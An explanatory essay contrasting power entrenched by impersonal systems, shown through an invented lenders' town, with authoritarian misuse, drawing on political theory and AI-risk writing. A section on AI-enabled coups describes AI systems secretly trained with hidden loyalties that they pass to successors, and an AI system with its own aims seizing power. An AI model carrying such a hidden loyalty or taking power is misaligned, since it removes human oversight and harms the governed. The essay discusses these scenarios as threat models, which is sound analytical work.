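# Entrenched power without identifiable beneficiaries, compared with authoritarian misuse

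## Power with a ruler and power without one

Power is entrenched without identifiable beneficiaries when rules, markets, offices or software keep favouring established interests, although nobody directs the arrangement or runs it for their own gain. In authoritarian misuse, which is more familiar, a known person or group deliberately uses institutions or technology to rule without effective checks. The difference matters in practice because the old remedies against a bad ruler, which are voting him out, prosecuting him or waiting for him to die, only work when there is a ruler.

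Two invented towns illustrate the difference. Each has four hundred households, forty of which have received nearly all the town's business loans for decades.

In the mayor's town, the money comes from one public loan fund. The mayor, who has been in office for thirty years, appoints the committee that runs the fund and tells its members whom to approve. They lend to his allies and keep his critics waiting. He also appoints the auditor, and the council has stopped asking questions, so nobody in town can overrule him.

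The lenders' town has no such fund or mayor. A dozen independent lenders compete for business there, and each scores applicants on past credit. A family that has borrowed and repaid scores well, so it can borrow again and raise its score. A parent with a good record can co-sign for a child, so the advantage passes to the next generation. A family that has never borrowed has no record, so it can't get the loan it needs to start one. The forty families may have got ahead because their grandparents lived near the first bank, but the original reason hardly matters now.

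Suppose that nine in ten households would repay a loan, both among the forty families and among the other 360. Lenders never learn this, because they see repayment only from people they have lent to. It doesn't pay any single lender to find out, either. If a lender takes a chance on an unknown household and the household defaults, that lender bears the whole loss. If the household repays, eleven rivals can see its new record and offer it a slightly cheaper loan next time. Every lender is acting sensibly, and none of them has anything against the 360.

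*TASRA*, a taxonomy of large-scale harms from AI (Critch and Russell, 2023), describes a darker version of the same loop. In its story, employers use a free algorithm to predict whether an applicant is likely to be arrested within the year. People who resemble past convicts can't find work, and some of them steal to get by. The police use the same algorithm to choose suspects, and every arrest feeds into the next prediction. This forecast makes itself true, whereas nobody ever tests the one in the lenders' town. Both stories are fiction, so they prove nothing about how common such loops are. Critch and Russell's real example is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market in minutes. The crash was a large harm with nobody in charge of it, but it isn't an example of entrenchment, because people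 stepped in and reversed the damage.

### What the terms mean

The standard definition of power comes from the German sociologist Max Weber (1922), who described it in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* as the probability that one actor in a social relationship can "carry out his own will despite resistance", whatever the basis for that probability. The mayor has power in this sense. He also has what Weber called *Herrschaft*, translated as "imperative control", which is the probability that a given group of people will obey a specific command.

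Weber distinguished economic pressure from command. A monopolist can dictate terms to its customers, and a big bank may be able to force other banks into a cartel, but neither has authority in his sense unless others obey its orders simply because they are orders. He admitted that the boundary is blurred, with many intermediate stages between ordinary debt and debt slavery.

The lenders' town is further from Weber's definition of power than the bank, which at least wanted its cartel. Nobody in the town wants the forty families to keep the loans, so the pattern reflects no will that anyone could resist. Each lender may have a little power over each applicant it turns down, but on Weber's definition nobody holds power through the pattern as a whole. Calling the pattern power requires a second notion, structural power, which is advantage or control that comes from a position in an arrangement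 of rules, markets or institutions, and not from anyone's command. "Structure" means whatever people find already in place when they act, in this case the scoring habit, the shared records and the eleven competitors. Whether structures can dominate people is a harder question with its own literature.

The lenders' scoring is also an impersonal decision system, meaning a set of rules, offices, market processes or software that settles many people's cases without any one person deciding them. Someone can still control such a system. Under what Weber called legal authority, people owe obedience to an "impersonal order" of law and obey an official only within the limits of the office, but officials still issue commands. Similarly, the mayor could replace his committee with a scoring formula and choose the weights so that his allies score highest. He would still be ruling through these impersonal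 decisions, even if he never looked at an application again.

Authoritarian misuse, by definition, requires both the deliberate use of power and missing checks on it. A mayor who steered loans to his friends and lost the next election over it would be corrupt, but he wouldn't be ruling unchecked. The auditor and the silent council make the mayor's town a small-scale case of authoritarian misuse.

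An arrangement is entrenched when it has become hard or unlikely to change, even if most people under it would prefer another. This could happen in either town, with 360 of the 400 households wanting a different system and failing to get it.

That leaves the phrase "without identifiable beneficiaries", which looks like a contradiction. If power favours somebody, surely one can find out whom, and in the lenders' town it would take a clerk an afternoon to copy forty surnames out of the ledgers. What the clerk would have is a list of people who fit a description, "households with a long credit record". They never organised to get the scoring rule, they don't operate it, and most of them have probably never thought about it. If one of the families moved away, the next household to build up a record would take its place and the system would run as before. The same goes for larger categories such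 as incumbents or owners. An arrangement can favour a category that anyone can describe while no person or group both gains from it and directs it. In the mayor's town one man does both, and his name is on the door. (Gaining without directing comes in several kinds, and some of them carry more responsibility than others.)

### Accident, misuse and structure

The word "misuse" in this contrast comes from debates about AI policy. By the late 2010s, people in that field commonly divided the dangers of AI into misuse, in which somebody used a system for bad ends, and accidents. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a research agenda, defined accidents as "unintended and harmful behavior" that may emerge from a machine-learning system.

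Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that dividing risks into misuse and accidents leaves out a great deal. Both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm, either the person who abused the technology or the system that failed, but technology also changes the situation in which people decide. Their historical example is the European railways before the First World War, which ran as designed and which nobody misused. Because the timetables interlocked, states had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent reading, this helped to bring about a war that many of those involved entered for defensive reasons, though historians still argue about how much the railways mattered.

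Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed testing whether a danger would drop if one agent had behaved differently. Someone taking the misuse perspective imagines a malicious person with other motives or no access, while someone taking the accident perspective imagines a more careful engineer. In both cases the danger drops. The structural perspective starts from the assumption that in many situations the danger would stay about the same. They compared this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off.

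The towns behave as the test predicts. If the mayor develops a conscience, loans become easier to get within a month. If only one of the twelve lenders does, it makes a few risky loans but loses its good new customers to the other eleven, and overall lending stays much the same.

But the test's result depends heavily on which agents one considers. If a regulator has the authority to make the lenders count rent payments as credit history, a change in one agent's behaviour does shift the pattern, and the lenders' town looks less structural. If any successor to the mayor would inherit the same pliant committee and the same temptation, removing him would change little beyond the surnames in the ledger, and the mayor's town starts to look structural. The test is therefore better at finding where a remedy might work than at sorting cases into types.

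Zwetsloot and Dafoe partly make this point themselves, since one of their main examples looks like an accident. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed someone, and commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the emergency brake off. They feared that an over-sensitive brake would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit.

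Entrenched power without a ruler could be seen as an accident, a misdeed or a structural problem. The AI researcher David Krueger (2023) addressed a broader version of this question in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* ("x-risk" is existential risk, the danger of human extinction or something comparable). He expects most such risk from AI to resemble climate change. He argues that "accident" suggests nobody could have known, when some of those involved almost certainly did, and that "misuse" suggests someone wanted the disaster, when hardly anybody does. He thinks most people are somewhat selfish and will trade a bit of everyone's safety for a large benefit to themselves.

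Some of the replies are as useful as the post. Rohin Shah pointed out that people do blame Boeing for the 737 MAX accidents, and that calling an accident "structural" seems to excuse everyone. Steven Byrnes defended a simple distinction between disasters that the people who switched on the system wanted and disasters that they didn't. Both objections seem right, but Byrnes's distinction is only about intention. It doesn't settle who was to blame or what would have prevented the harm.

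An earlier forum post, *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, proposed treating structure as a way of looking at any risk, so that it makes no sense to ask what share of AI risk is "structural". In the comments, its author called the extra category mostly confusing and wrote that things go wrong through malice, incompetence or incentives, and often through a complicated mixture of the three. Similarly, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which uses three categories of its own, cites an analysis of more than 1,600 documented AI risks in which many fit no single category cleanly.

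The three-way division has survived, but the third category has changed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and "systemic risks", which come from the wide deployment of very capable AI across society and the economy. This definition is based on how widely AI is deployed and leaves open whether anyone is in charge. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, stay closer to the 2019 test. They count harms as structural if no change in one person's behaviour, one system's alignment (roughly, whether it pursues the goals its developers intended) or one system's safety controls would have prevented them. They note that their risk areas overlap, and they leave structural risks out of their plan because these often call for new norms or institutions,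 which an AI developer can't easily create.

Their definition of misuse, in which a user turns a system to harmful ends against the developer's intent, is too narrow for this comparison. It leaves out a government that builds its own surveillance system and uses it as planned, which may be the worst case of all. Critch and Russell put states that deploy AI as a weapon in war or law enforcement in a separate category. Authoritarian misuse here includes rulers who use their own systems as well as those who hijack someone else's.

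### Five questions for any case

If most real cases are mixtures, a label such as "tyranny" or "structure" hides about as much as it reveals. It is more useful to ask the same questions about every case and expect some answers to fit one label and some the other. Critch and Russell classify harms by whose actions led to them, whether the actors were unified and whether they acted deliberately. Those questions cover how an arrangement came about, but not who profits from it or what would stop it, so the list needs those two questions as well.

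1. Who decides? In the mayor's town, the mayor. In the lenders' town a dozen firms each decide their own cases, and nobody decides who gets credit in the town. One should be a little suspicious of that second kind of answer. *No One to Blame* (2026), a study of why nobody ends up answerable for harm from AI, describes responsibility that thins out across teams until no single actor can be identified, and also actors who actively shift accountability onto others. From outside, the two can look alike.

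2. Who gains? The same forty families on paper, in both towns. The mayor gains as well, in loyalty, and his allies know whom to thank. A borrower in the lenders' town owes nobody anything except the instalments.

3. Who intended it? Here a yes or no is too crude. A comment under *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* borrows a scale from law: intent, then oblique intent (a known side effect), recklessness, negligence and, at the bottom, accident. The mayor is at the top. The lenders start near the bottom, but they needn't stay there. Once somebody shows them that their scoring shuts out 360 families who would mostly repay, and they carry on, the exclusion is a known side effect. Not a single loan has changed, and the moral description has.

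4. Who could change it? The mayor could, this afternoon. No lender could alone. All twelve together might, or a legislature, or a public fund that covered the losses on first loans. The answer can also acquire names over time. If the lenders formed an association and lobbied against such a fund, there would still be nobody deciding who gets credit, and there would now be an identifiable group standing in the way of change.

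5. How would it end? The mayor can lose office, and at some point he will die. His successor may keep the system going, but there is at least a moment at which it could stop. The lenders' town has no such moment. Lenders retire, borrowers die and new firms open, and the scoring goes on through all of it, until somebody changes the rule, the records or the reasons each lender has for using them.

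## Tyranny and authoritarian misuse: power that someone holds

Political writers have called the mayor's kind of power tyranny since ancient Greece. In the *Politics*, written in the fourth century BC, Aristotle sorted governments by how many people rule and in whose interest. A single man who rules for the common good is a king, and one who rules for himself is a tyrant. A few rich men who rule for themselves are an oligarchy. Later in the work, he added that a tyrant answers to nobody and rules people who don't want him.

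The English philosopher John Locke cared more about the limits of an office. In *Two Treatises of Government* (1689) he defined tyranny as "the exercise of power beyond right" and distinguished it from usurpation, taking an office that belongs to someone else. Even a rightful king becomes a tyrant once he governs by his own will instead of the law, and for his private advantage instead of his subjects' good. Locke thought minor officials could also become tyrants, as could groups such as the Thirty, who ruled Athens after its defeat by Sparta.

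Both definitions presuppose someone with discretion, meaning someone who could have acted otherwise. Locke uses the word himself when he allows rulers prerogative, the power "to act according to discretion, for the public good", without a law and sometimes even against one. A tyrant uses the same freedom for his own benefit. Aristotle's definition also requires a person who chooses, because whether a sole ruler is a king or a tyrant depends on what he aims at.

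The scoring rule in the lenders' town fits neither definition. It has no interests, and it holds no office whose limits it could exceed. Aristotle's oligarchy comes closest, since the arrangement does favour a few, but the forty families would have to rule and they don't. (Hannah Arendt later extended Aristotle's list with bureaucracy, which she called rule by nobody.)

Authoritarian misuse overlaps with tyranny, but a ruler without checks can commit it for unselfish reasons. A general who cancels elections because he believes the voters will ruin the country might not be a tyrant by Aristotle's definition, but his rule would still be authoritarian misuse. Nearly every dictator claims to serve the public, and outsiders can't inspect his motives, but they can usually see whether a court or a parliament can still stop him.

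### The people a ruler depends on

Even a ruler with no legal limits needs other people to carry out his orders. Svolik (2012), in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, argues that every dictator therefore has two problems. He has to control the population, which might rise against him, and share power with the insiders who help him rule but might replace him.

Insiders topple dictators more often than popular uprisings do. Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost office by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Coups removed 205 of them, about two-thirds. Popular uprisings removed 32, and another 30 gave way to public pressure for democracy. Assassins and foreign armies removed the rest. The count excludes dictators who died of natural causes or stepped down according to the rules, so it shows only who toppled dictators, not how often dictators fall. It may also understate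 the role of protesters, because generals sometimes move against a ruler after weeks of street protests.

Svolik uses game theory to explain why dictators struggle to share power. A dictator can promise his allies a share of it, but no independent court can make him keep the promise. The allies can only threaten to remove him. If he dismisses a minister and puts his nephew in charge of the secret police, they can't tell whether he is grabbing power or just replacing a bad minister. A failed coup would probably get them killed, so they do nothing. After enough steps like this, he controls so much of the army and the treasury that they can no longer threaten him credibly. Svolik calls this an established autocracy. Regular party committee meetings make it less likely because they give the allies a chance to notice what the ruler is doing while they can still object.

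Controlling the population can make a dictator dependent on his soldiers. If he fears an uprising, he needs them to be willing to fire on the crowd, and they know it. The more he relies on them, the more they can demand, and sometimes they end up running the government themselves.

Selectorate theory addresses a similar subject, with less detail about conspiracies and more about money. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) describes any political system by the size of two groups. The selectorate is everyone with an institutional say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition is the smallest set of people whose support the leader needs to stay in office. The theory is meant to apply to every kind of organisation. *Political Favoritism and Regime Stability*, a Harvard Growth Lab talk by one of the people who developed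 it, gives the royal family in Saudi Arabia and the shareholders in a company as examples of the people with a say.

When the winning coalition is small, leaders buy support with private favours, and when it is large they put more effort into good public policy. A hypothetical ruler with $100 million who needs a thousand supporters can give each one $100,000. If he needs five million supporters, the same money comes to only $20 each, and he would do better to spend it on roads or hospitals that all of them can use. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues use this reasoning to explain cronyism and corruption without assuming that corrupt leaders are worse people than honest ones.

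A larger selectorate makes a ruler's supporters more loyal, because a supporter who joins a challenger risks being dropped after the challenger wins. If the ruler's thousand supporters come from a selectorate of two thousand, a defector's chances of being kept are about even. If they come from a selectorate of a million, his chances are roughly one in a thousand, so he stays with the ruler and accepts smaller rewards. The rules for rulers in *Selectorate Theory*, a short summary on LessWrong, include keeping the coalition small and the pool of replacements large.

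Critics have found serious problems with the theory. *Power Tool or Dull Blade?*, an assessment of its use for autocracies, questions whether "selectorate" and "winning coalition" mean much in countries where no formal institution governs how one leader replaces another. The theory's founders had claimed that most of the benefits of democracy really come from large winning coalitions, but Clarke and Stone (2008) showed in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* that the statistical method behind this claim introduces omitted variable bias, so effects that seem to come from coalition size may have other causes. Neither objection undermines the modest claim that matters here, that a ruler always needs some people and those people can cause him trouble.

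### Soldiers, officials and workers who refuse

In March 1920 a rebel naval brigade marched into Berlin, and a civil servant named Wolfgang Kapp declared himself chancellor of Germany. The army's leaders wouldn't fight the rebels, so the elected government fled. But Kapp gave up after four days, because senior officials ignored his orders, the central bank refused him money, and a general strike stopped the trains and cut off the city's power.

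In Berlin, soldiers nearly gave the rebels control of the country by refusing to fire on them, and clerks and railwaymen then defeated the rebels by refusing to work. A coup doesn't need many active helpers. *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, notes that a few battalions have sometimes seized power by persuading the rest of the army to stay out of it. But the plotter still needs a great many people to do nothing at first and then to keep working for him.

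People often go along rather than refuse. The Khmer Rouge killed about a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979 and found enough people to help. The possibility of refusal is therefore an unreliable protection, but it makes some projects harder. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million to operate. Anyone attempting something on that scale has to persuade, pay or frighten a lot of people, and risks some of them talking to journalists.

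Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, said in a December 2025 interview with Qureshi that launching a coup or invading a country has always required many people's cooperation, which limits how extreme the plan can be. She expects AI to remove that limit.

### How AI could make the helpers unnecessary

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how a small group could seize control of a state once AI systems can do most of the work that now requires people.

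The process could start innocently, with an army or a ministry replacing some of its staff with AI because AI is cheaper or faster and a rival country's army is doing the same. Each replacement also removes someone who might have refused an illegal order. In selectorate theory's terms, this shrinks the winning coalition, the group of supporters a ruler needs to stay in power. In the extreme case, the ruler needs no supporters and so has none to pay.

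Much then depends on whom the new staff obey. Under what Weber called legal authority, a lieutenant may have to obey the president in war but not when he orders the arrest of parliament. Developers could try to build the same limits into military AI. They could also train it to follow any order from the head of state, perhaps because he insists on it or because nobody thought about the difference. He could then order the army to keep him in power, and there would be no lieutenant to refuse.

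But a usurper needn't hold office. If someone at an AI company secretly trained its systems to serve him, the systems could work normally for years while the company sold them to the government and the armed forces. They might help build their successors and pass the hidden loyalty on. Company executives have never before had a way to command their own country's army, let alone another's, so this changes who could attempt a coup. 80,000 Hours adds that a group with a large advantage in hacking might take over military systems it had no part in building.

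Exclusive access makes all of this easier. A group that keeps the most capable systems to itself can use them to plan, persuade and break into networks, while its opponents work with weaker tools. The opponents may also be unable to detect a hidden loyalty in a system, since doing so could require another system about as capable as the one they are inspecting. The group's lead might last if AI systems speed up AI research, so that whoever is ahead pulls further ahead.

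Once the group is in power, the people it governs lose their usual means of pressure. A general strike can't stop trains that run without drivers. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to care whether its citizens are healthy or educated. Hadshar compares this to the "resource curse" of autocracies that depend on oil revenue. According to 80,000 Hours, AI could also preserve a dictator's values after his death, which could affect how long such a regime lasts.

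Nobody has attempted such a coup, so the argument rests on extrapolation. It is hard to dispute that if machines do the work of soldiers and officials and obey one man, soldiers and officials can't stop him by refusing. It is less clear whether armies and governments would automate that far without safeguards. 80,000 Hours cites a survey in which leading AI researchers gave even odds of AI doing every human task by 2047, but of AI taking over every human occupation only by 2116. It also lists reasons why power might stay spread out: AI may be less capable than its developers hope, rivals may catch up quickly, and almost everyone, including most people who are powerful today, would lose if a handful of others took control.

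Hadshar accepts that last point as the strongest objection to her view. She answers that people with a common interest often fail to act on it. Events may move faster than courts and legislatures, a war or mass unemployment may take up everyone's attention, and some of the elites who could resist may be getting so rich that they don't try. This seems right, but it explains only how resistance could fail, not how likely that is.

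The usurper might still depend on the AI itself. A reader commenting on the online version of *AI-Enabled Coups* observed that somebody who seizes power with AI has to trust it. He can't easily ask people to supervise it, because most people oppose what he is doing, so a system with aims of its own could use the opportunity to seize power for itself. Dictators have always faced a similar risk from the generals they promoted. 80,000 Hours thinks this fear could deter some plotters. It might not deter those who are sure their system is loyal.

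Preventing one seizure of power can make another easier. Giving a government more control over AI companies makes it harder for company executives to plan a coup, but easier for government officials. This trade-off makes sense only because each danger comes from identifiable people.

### A definition that requires an actor

*Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (Stead and Hobbs, 2026) proposes a definition of the worst outcomes. Extreme concentration occurs when AI enables "a single actor or small group of actors" to gain enough power to severely disempower a majority of people, and they use that power to do so and entrench the result so that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

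Stead and Hobbs borrow their definition of power from Weber, and under that definition only an actor can have power. They therefore exclude entrenched power without a ruler before they discuss AI.

Each part of the definition gives regulators something to look for. On the acquisition of power, for instance, Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced semiconductors, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. These companies might use their position to gain power, and they might also refuse to supply a usurper who needs their chips. Either way, regulators know which companies to approach. The definition also limits the subject, which would be useless for deciding what to do first if it covered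 every kind of inequality.

Two of the ways Stead and Hobbs list for power to become entrenched can produce outcomes that their definition leaves out. One is "human redundancy", in which people lose their influence because nobody needs their labour, military service or cooperation any more. The other is that societies come to depend on AI because the alternatives have disappeared. Stead and Hobbs describe these as ways for actors to secure their power, but both can happen without anyone trying to do so. A thousand companies could each automate to keep up with the others and leave most people just as powerless, and the definition wouldn't cover this if no small group ended up in control.

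In a smaller example, 80,000 Hours worries that AI advisers might favour the companies that built them, either because the companies trained them to or because nobody considered how training might skew their advice. The advice could be identical in both cases. A company that deliberately trains its advisers this way is using AI to gain influence, which is how Stead and Hobbs's definition begins. But if the bias comes from careless training, the company gains influence it never sought and may not know it has, and it's unclear whether it counts as having acquired power.

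"Small group of actors" is also vague about whether the actors must share a plan. The twelve lenders are few in number but don't act together, so they could qualify only if a shared plan isn't required. The distinction matters for AI, where a few companies dominate but compete fiercely with each other.

Hadshar finds it hard to separate deliberate power-seeking from structural forces. When Qureshi suggested that deliberate power-seekers were more worrying, she agreed on balance and said we would probably end up in a world where powerful people act strategically. But she wondered whether some structural forces should be treated as adversaries even though they aren't agents, and said she was confused about what the distinction is. In one of her scenarios, elections continue in the United States while party insiders choose the candidates with the help of biased AI, voters pick whoever offers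 the best state handouts, and a few oligarchs decide foreign policy. There are identifiable people at the top in this scenario, but they didn't seize power on a particular day, and a fair amount of it would work even if the oligarchs had never planned it.

A definition can reasonably leave some cases to other definitions. The exclusion does harm only if people take it to mean that the excluded cases are less dangerous, or if everyone watching for entrenchment is looking for a culprit. They could then miss the early stages of a case in which a culprit appears later. 80,000 Hours describes such a case, in which economic forces first give one company or country more political power than everyone else combined, and a small group then seizes control of it.

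### Authoritarian practices inside democracies

Authoritarian misuse can happen in democracies too. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) treats authoritarianism as a set of practices that can occur under any government, such as punishing people before they have done anything or maintaining safeguards that don't restrain anyone. The study compared six AI systems in six countries, following each through ten stages from the original idea to its current state. The researchers found the features that enable such practices in both democracies and autocracies, in varying combinations, although they had expected the features to differ a good deal between the two.

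Some of the cases are plain authoritarian misuse, with an obvious ruler behind them. Moscow's metro introduced Sfera, a facial recognition system, as a convenient way to pay for a ticket. By 2022 it had led to the detention of 141 people for taking part in protests, and some former protesters reported that police arrested them before public holidays, when no protest had started. Russia's law on biometric data exempts law enforcement and the intelligence services. In Xinjiang, the Chinese authorities combine biometric, medical, location and other records in one policing platform that explicitly targets Uyghurs.

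The American company Flock Safety is the borderline case. Its cameras read number plates in more than 6,000 US cities. Police forces use them, but so do businesses and homeowners' associations, which own the data their cameras collect. These private owners generally have no legal or ethical training. They and the police share data informally, which gives federal agencies a way around state laws that restrict it. Officers have to record why they search the database, but investigators found entries so vague that an audit would be pointless. Flock can't detect abuse by its users. Sania and colleagues conclude that no actor is clearly responsible, and that this is partly why the network is hard to regulate or dismantle.

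An officer who uses the cameras to follow someone without a good reason is misusing them, and he can be identified. The network as a whole doesn't meet the definition of authoritarian misuse used here, because its thousands of owners and users make their own decisions and nobody rules through it. It resembles the lenders' town, with the police as one of the customers. The resemblance is incomplete because Flock designs the product and profits from every sale, and a legislature could impose rules on it at any time.

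Central control made Sfera dangerous, but in Amsterdam it allowed a few officials to stop SlimmeCheck, a system the city had built itself to detect welfare fraud. In testing, SlimmeCheck was more likely to wrongly flag applications from people who weren't Dutch citizens or had non-Western nationalities. City officials had ordered evaluations, which showed that the system performed worse than the existing process, and they shut it down. It is the only one of the six systems that its operators are confirmed to have dismantled.

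That case is also a reason for some caution about the general finding. Sania and colleagues looked for features that enable authoritarian practices and left features that restrain those practices for later research. Their six systems differ greatly in scale and purpose, and they could study only systems with enough public documentation in English. So finding similar features in London and Moscow doesn't show that those features have similar effects in both cities. A Londoner whom the police wrongly stop after a facial recognition match can complain to a newspaper or go to court, and both of these checks are outside the camera system.

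## Does power need someone who holds it?

Weber defined power as getting one's own will done, so under his definition it always belongs to somebody. Political scientists have argued since the 1950s about how much his definition leaves out. As they widened it, they included cases in which the holder was harder to find, and some concluded that power doesn't need a holder.

### Winning votes and avoiding them

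The American political scientist Robert Dahl, in *The Concept of Power* (1957), proposed that one actor has power over another to the extent that he can change what the other does. A policeman who sends traffic down a side street has power over the drivers, because most of them would otherwise have gone straight on. A man on a street corner who orders drivers to keep to the right has no power over them, because they would have done so anyway.

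Dahl measured A's power over B in a given matter as the probability that B does something if A acts, minus the probability that B does it if A doesn't. In his example, a student has a one in a hundred chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. If his professor threatens to fail him, the chance rises to 99 in a hundred, so the professor's power over the student's holiday reading is 0.98. A doesn't have to intend the effect. A father whose son goes swimming every time he is asked to mow the lawn has power over his son, although the effect is the opposite of what the father wants.

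In the lenders' town, the result of the subtraction depends on whether the question is about one household or about lending overall. If eleven lenders have turned a household down, the twelfth decides whether it gets a loan, and so has a great deal of power over that household. That lender still has almost no power over the general pattern of lending.

Dahl studied politics in New Haven, Connecticut, by looking at decisions about urban redevelopment, schools and party nominations. He recorded who had proposed the successful plans, who had vetoed other plans and who had lost, and then counted the successes. Different people won in different areas, so he concluded that no single elite ran the city. His ally Nelson Polsby thought open conflict was the closest thing to an experiment on power, because it shows who prevails when people want different things. The British theorist Steven Lukes pointed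 out in *Power* (1974) that Dahl's definition of power doesn't require conflict, so the requirement came from the method.

Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected in 1962 that counting victories measures power only in disputes that take place. A politician who can keep a question from coming up doesn't have to win a vote on it. They used the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider's phrase "mobilization of bias" for the rules and habits that let some conflicts into politics and keep others out. They later called the suppression of a demand a "nondecision". One example they described was in Baltimore, where the mayor and business leaders made appointments and set up task forces to stop black residents' demands from becoming a political threat.

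A nondecision still needs somebody to make it, and Bachrach and Baratz also required a grievance that a researcher could find, even if people had expressed it only in private. If nobody was complaining, Bachrach and Baratz presumed that people agreed with the way things were. They suggested that whether this agreement was genuine might be a question for a philosopher.

Lukes argued that the most effective use of power may be to prevent grievances from arising, by shaping what people want or can imagine. People may accept a low position because it seems natural or because they know of no alternative. He also thought earlier writers had paid too much attention to individual decisions, because the ordinary practices of institutions can keep a question out of politics without anyone choosing that result.

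This raised serious problems of evidence. Polsby objected that an outsider who assigns "real" interests to people can dismiss anything they say to the contrary. Raymond Wolfinger, another pluralist, added that when people don't act as a theory of their interests predicts, there is no way to tell whether someone has exercised power over them or the theory is wrong.

Lukes answered that a researcher must give reasons to believe that people would otherwise have acted differently, and identify what stopped them. One source of evidence is what people do when they get an opportunity. Under the Indian caste system, which outsiders often described as a case of real consensus, lower castes adopted Brahmin customs to raise their status, although this was theoretically forbidden. Many Untouchables also converted to Islam, Christianity or Buddhism, which preached equality. Lukes admitted that such evidence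 is never conclusive, but it at least shows that a lack of open protest is weak evidence of consent.

### The steel company that kept quiet

Lukes found his best example in *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971), in which Matthew Crenson asked why some American cities had been so slow to make an issue of dirty air. Crenson showed that neither pollution levels nor population make-up fully explained the differences. He then compared Gary and East Chicago, neighbouring cities in Indiana with similar populations and equally dirty air. East Chicago passed pollution controls in 1949, but Gary didn't until 1962.

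U.S. Steel had built Gary and dominated its economy, and the city had a strong party organisation, while East Chicago had several steel companies and no strong party. Crenson concluded that for years nobody in Gary raised the issue of pollution because they expected U.S. Steel to object. When activists did raise it, company executives agreed that pollution was terrible and then did nothing. One activist thought that "if only there had been a fight", something might have come of it. The company seldom intervened in the city's deliberations, but according to Crenson it still influenced the contents of the pollution law that Gary eventually passed.

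Crenson tested his explanation using interviews with political leaders in 51 cities. Air pollution tended to get less attention where industry had a reputation for power and where business development was already a local concern. He thought this was partly because industry would pay for pollution controls and so had a strong reason to resist them, while the benefits were spread so thinly across the city that few people would fight for them.

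Polsby's objection applies here too, because infinitely many things fail to happen in any city and a researcher could pick whichever ones suited him. Crenson had a good reason to pick pollution controls, since East Chicago, next door to Gary, did adopt them. His explanation of the contrast is less secure than the contrast itself. Gary differed from East Chicago in both its dominant employer and its party organisation, and a comparison of two cities can't separate the effects of these. The larger comparison helps, but it relies partly on industry's reputation for power, which may be wrong.

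The residents may also have understood the choice perfectly well and preferred dirty air to the risk of losing their jobs. Lukes thought it obvious that they would rather not be poisoned, but he added the condition that clean air wouldn't mean more unemployment. If jobs really were at risk, the silence in Gary could have been a sensible response to dependence on one employer. The company would still have had power, but it would have come from the company's position in the city and not from any influence over what people wanted. (Whether governments that depend on private investment are in the same position as Gary is a larger question.)

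Crenson's study makes a fairly good case that power doesn't require an act, but it doesn't show that power can exist without someone who holds it. U.S. Steel was an identifiable company, and its managers could have supported the controls.

### Who runs the state, and what the economy demands of it

Marxists were having a similar argument about the state. They agreed that governments in capitalist countries mostly protect the interests of capital, but disagreed about why. In *The State in Capitalist Society* (1969), the British political sociologist Ralph Miliband explained it partly by who ran the state. He argued that members of the capitalist class held government office themselves, and that those who ran the rest of the state tended to share their background and social circle.

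The Marxist theorist Nicos Poulantzas, in *The Problem of the Capitalist State* (1969), praised Miliband's book for demolishing the usual picture of Western democracy, but thought its method was mistaken. Pluralists said that many separate elites shared power, and Miliband replied with evidence that these elites together formed a ruling class. Poulantzas thought this reply conceded too much, because it accepted the pluralists' idea of an elite.

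He mainly objected to explaining the state by the people in it. He argued that if the state does what the dominant class needs, the system itself is the reason. An official's family background matters less than his office, which gives him the task of carrying out the state's role in a capitalist economy. On this view, a cabinet of miners' sons would presumably have to protect investment much as a cabinet of bankers' sons would.

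Miliband, in *The Capitalist State* (1970), replied that he had described such constraints repeatedly, though perhaps he should have stressed them more. But if they determined everything the state did, he argued, ministers would only be carrying out what the system required. He called this view "structural super-determinism" and thought it politically dangerous because it implied no real difference between a capitalist state run by constitutional politicians and one run by fascists. He said the Communist International had made that mistake when it underestimated what a Nazi victory would mean for German workers.

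This is a good objection to the extreme position, but Poulantzas didn't quite hold that position, since he said the state had "relative autonomy". Miliband thought this changed little, because a state that is free of the capitalists' control but bound by the system still ends up doing what the capitalists need.

If officials' background matters most, recruiting different people should change what the state does, but if the economy matters most, the new recruits will soon behave like the old ones. Both could easily matter, and the balance between them could differ from one policy to another.

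Lukes thought Poulantzas had offered a false choice between studying structures and studying motives, since any decent explanation needs both. He also objected to defining power as an effect of structure. In his view, anyone who says that people exercised power assumes that those people could have acted differently. If nobody could have, the outcome is structural determination, and calling that power as well only causes confusion.

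### "Nobody to Shoot?"

More than thirty years later, the American political theorist Clarissa Hayward challenged this assumption. Hayward (2006), in *On power and responsibility*, objected that Lukes's sharp line between power and structure excluded many serious and unequal limits on freedom. She proposed judging power relations by how far the people they affect can help reshape them. Hayward and Lukes (2008) took turns defending their positions in *Nobody to shoot?*.

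They agree that structures limit people's choices without fully determining them, and that the limits worth studying are those society creates and could remove. They disagree about what to call these limits when nobody in particular is responsible.

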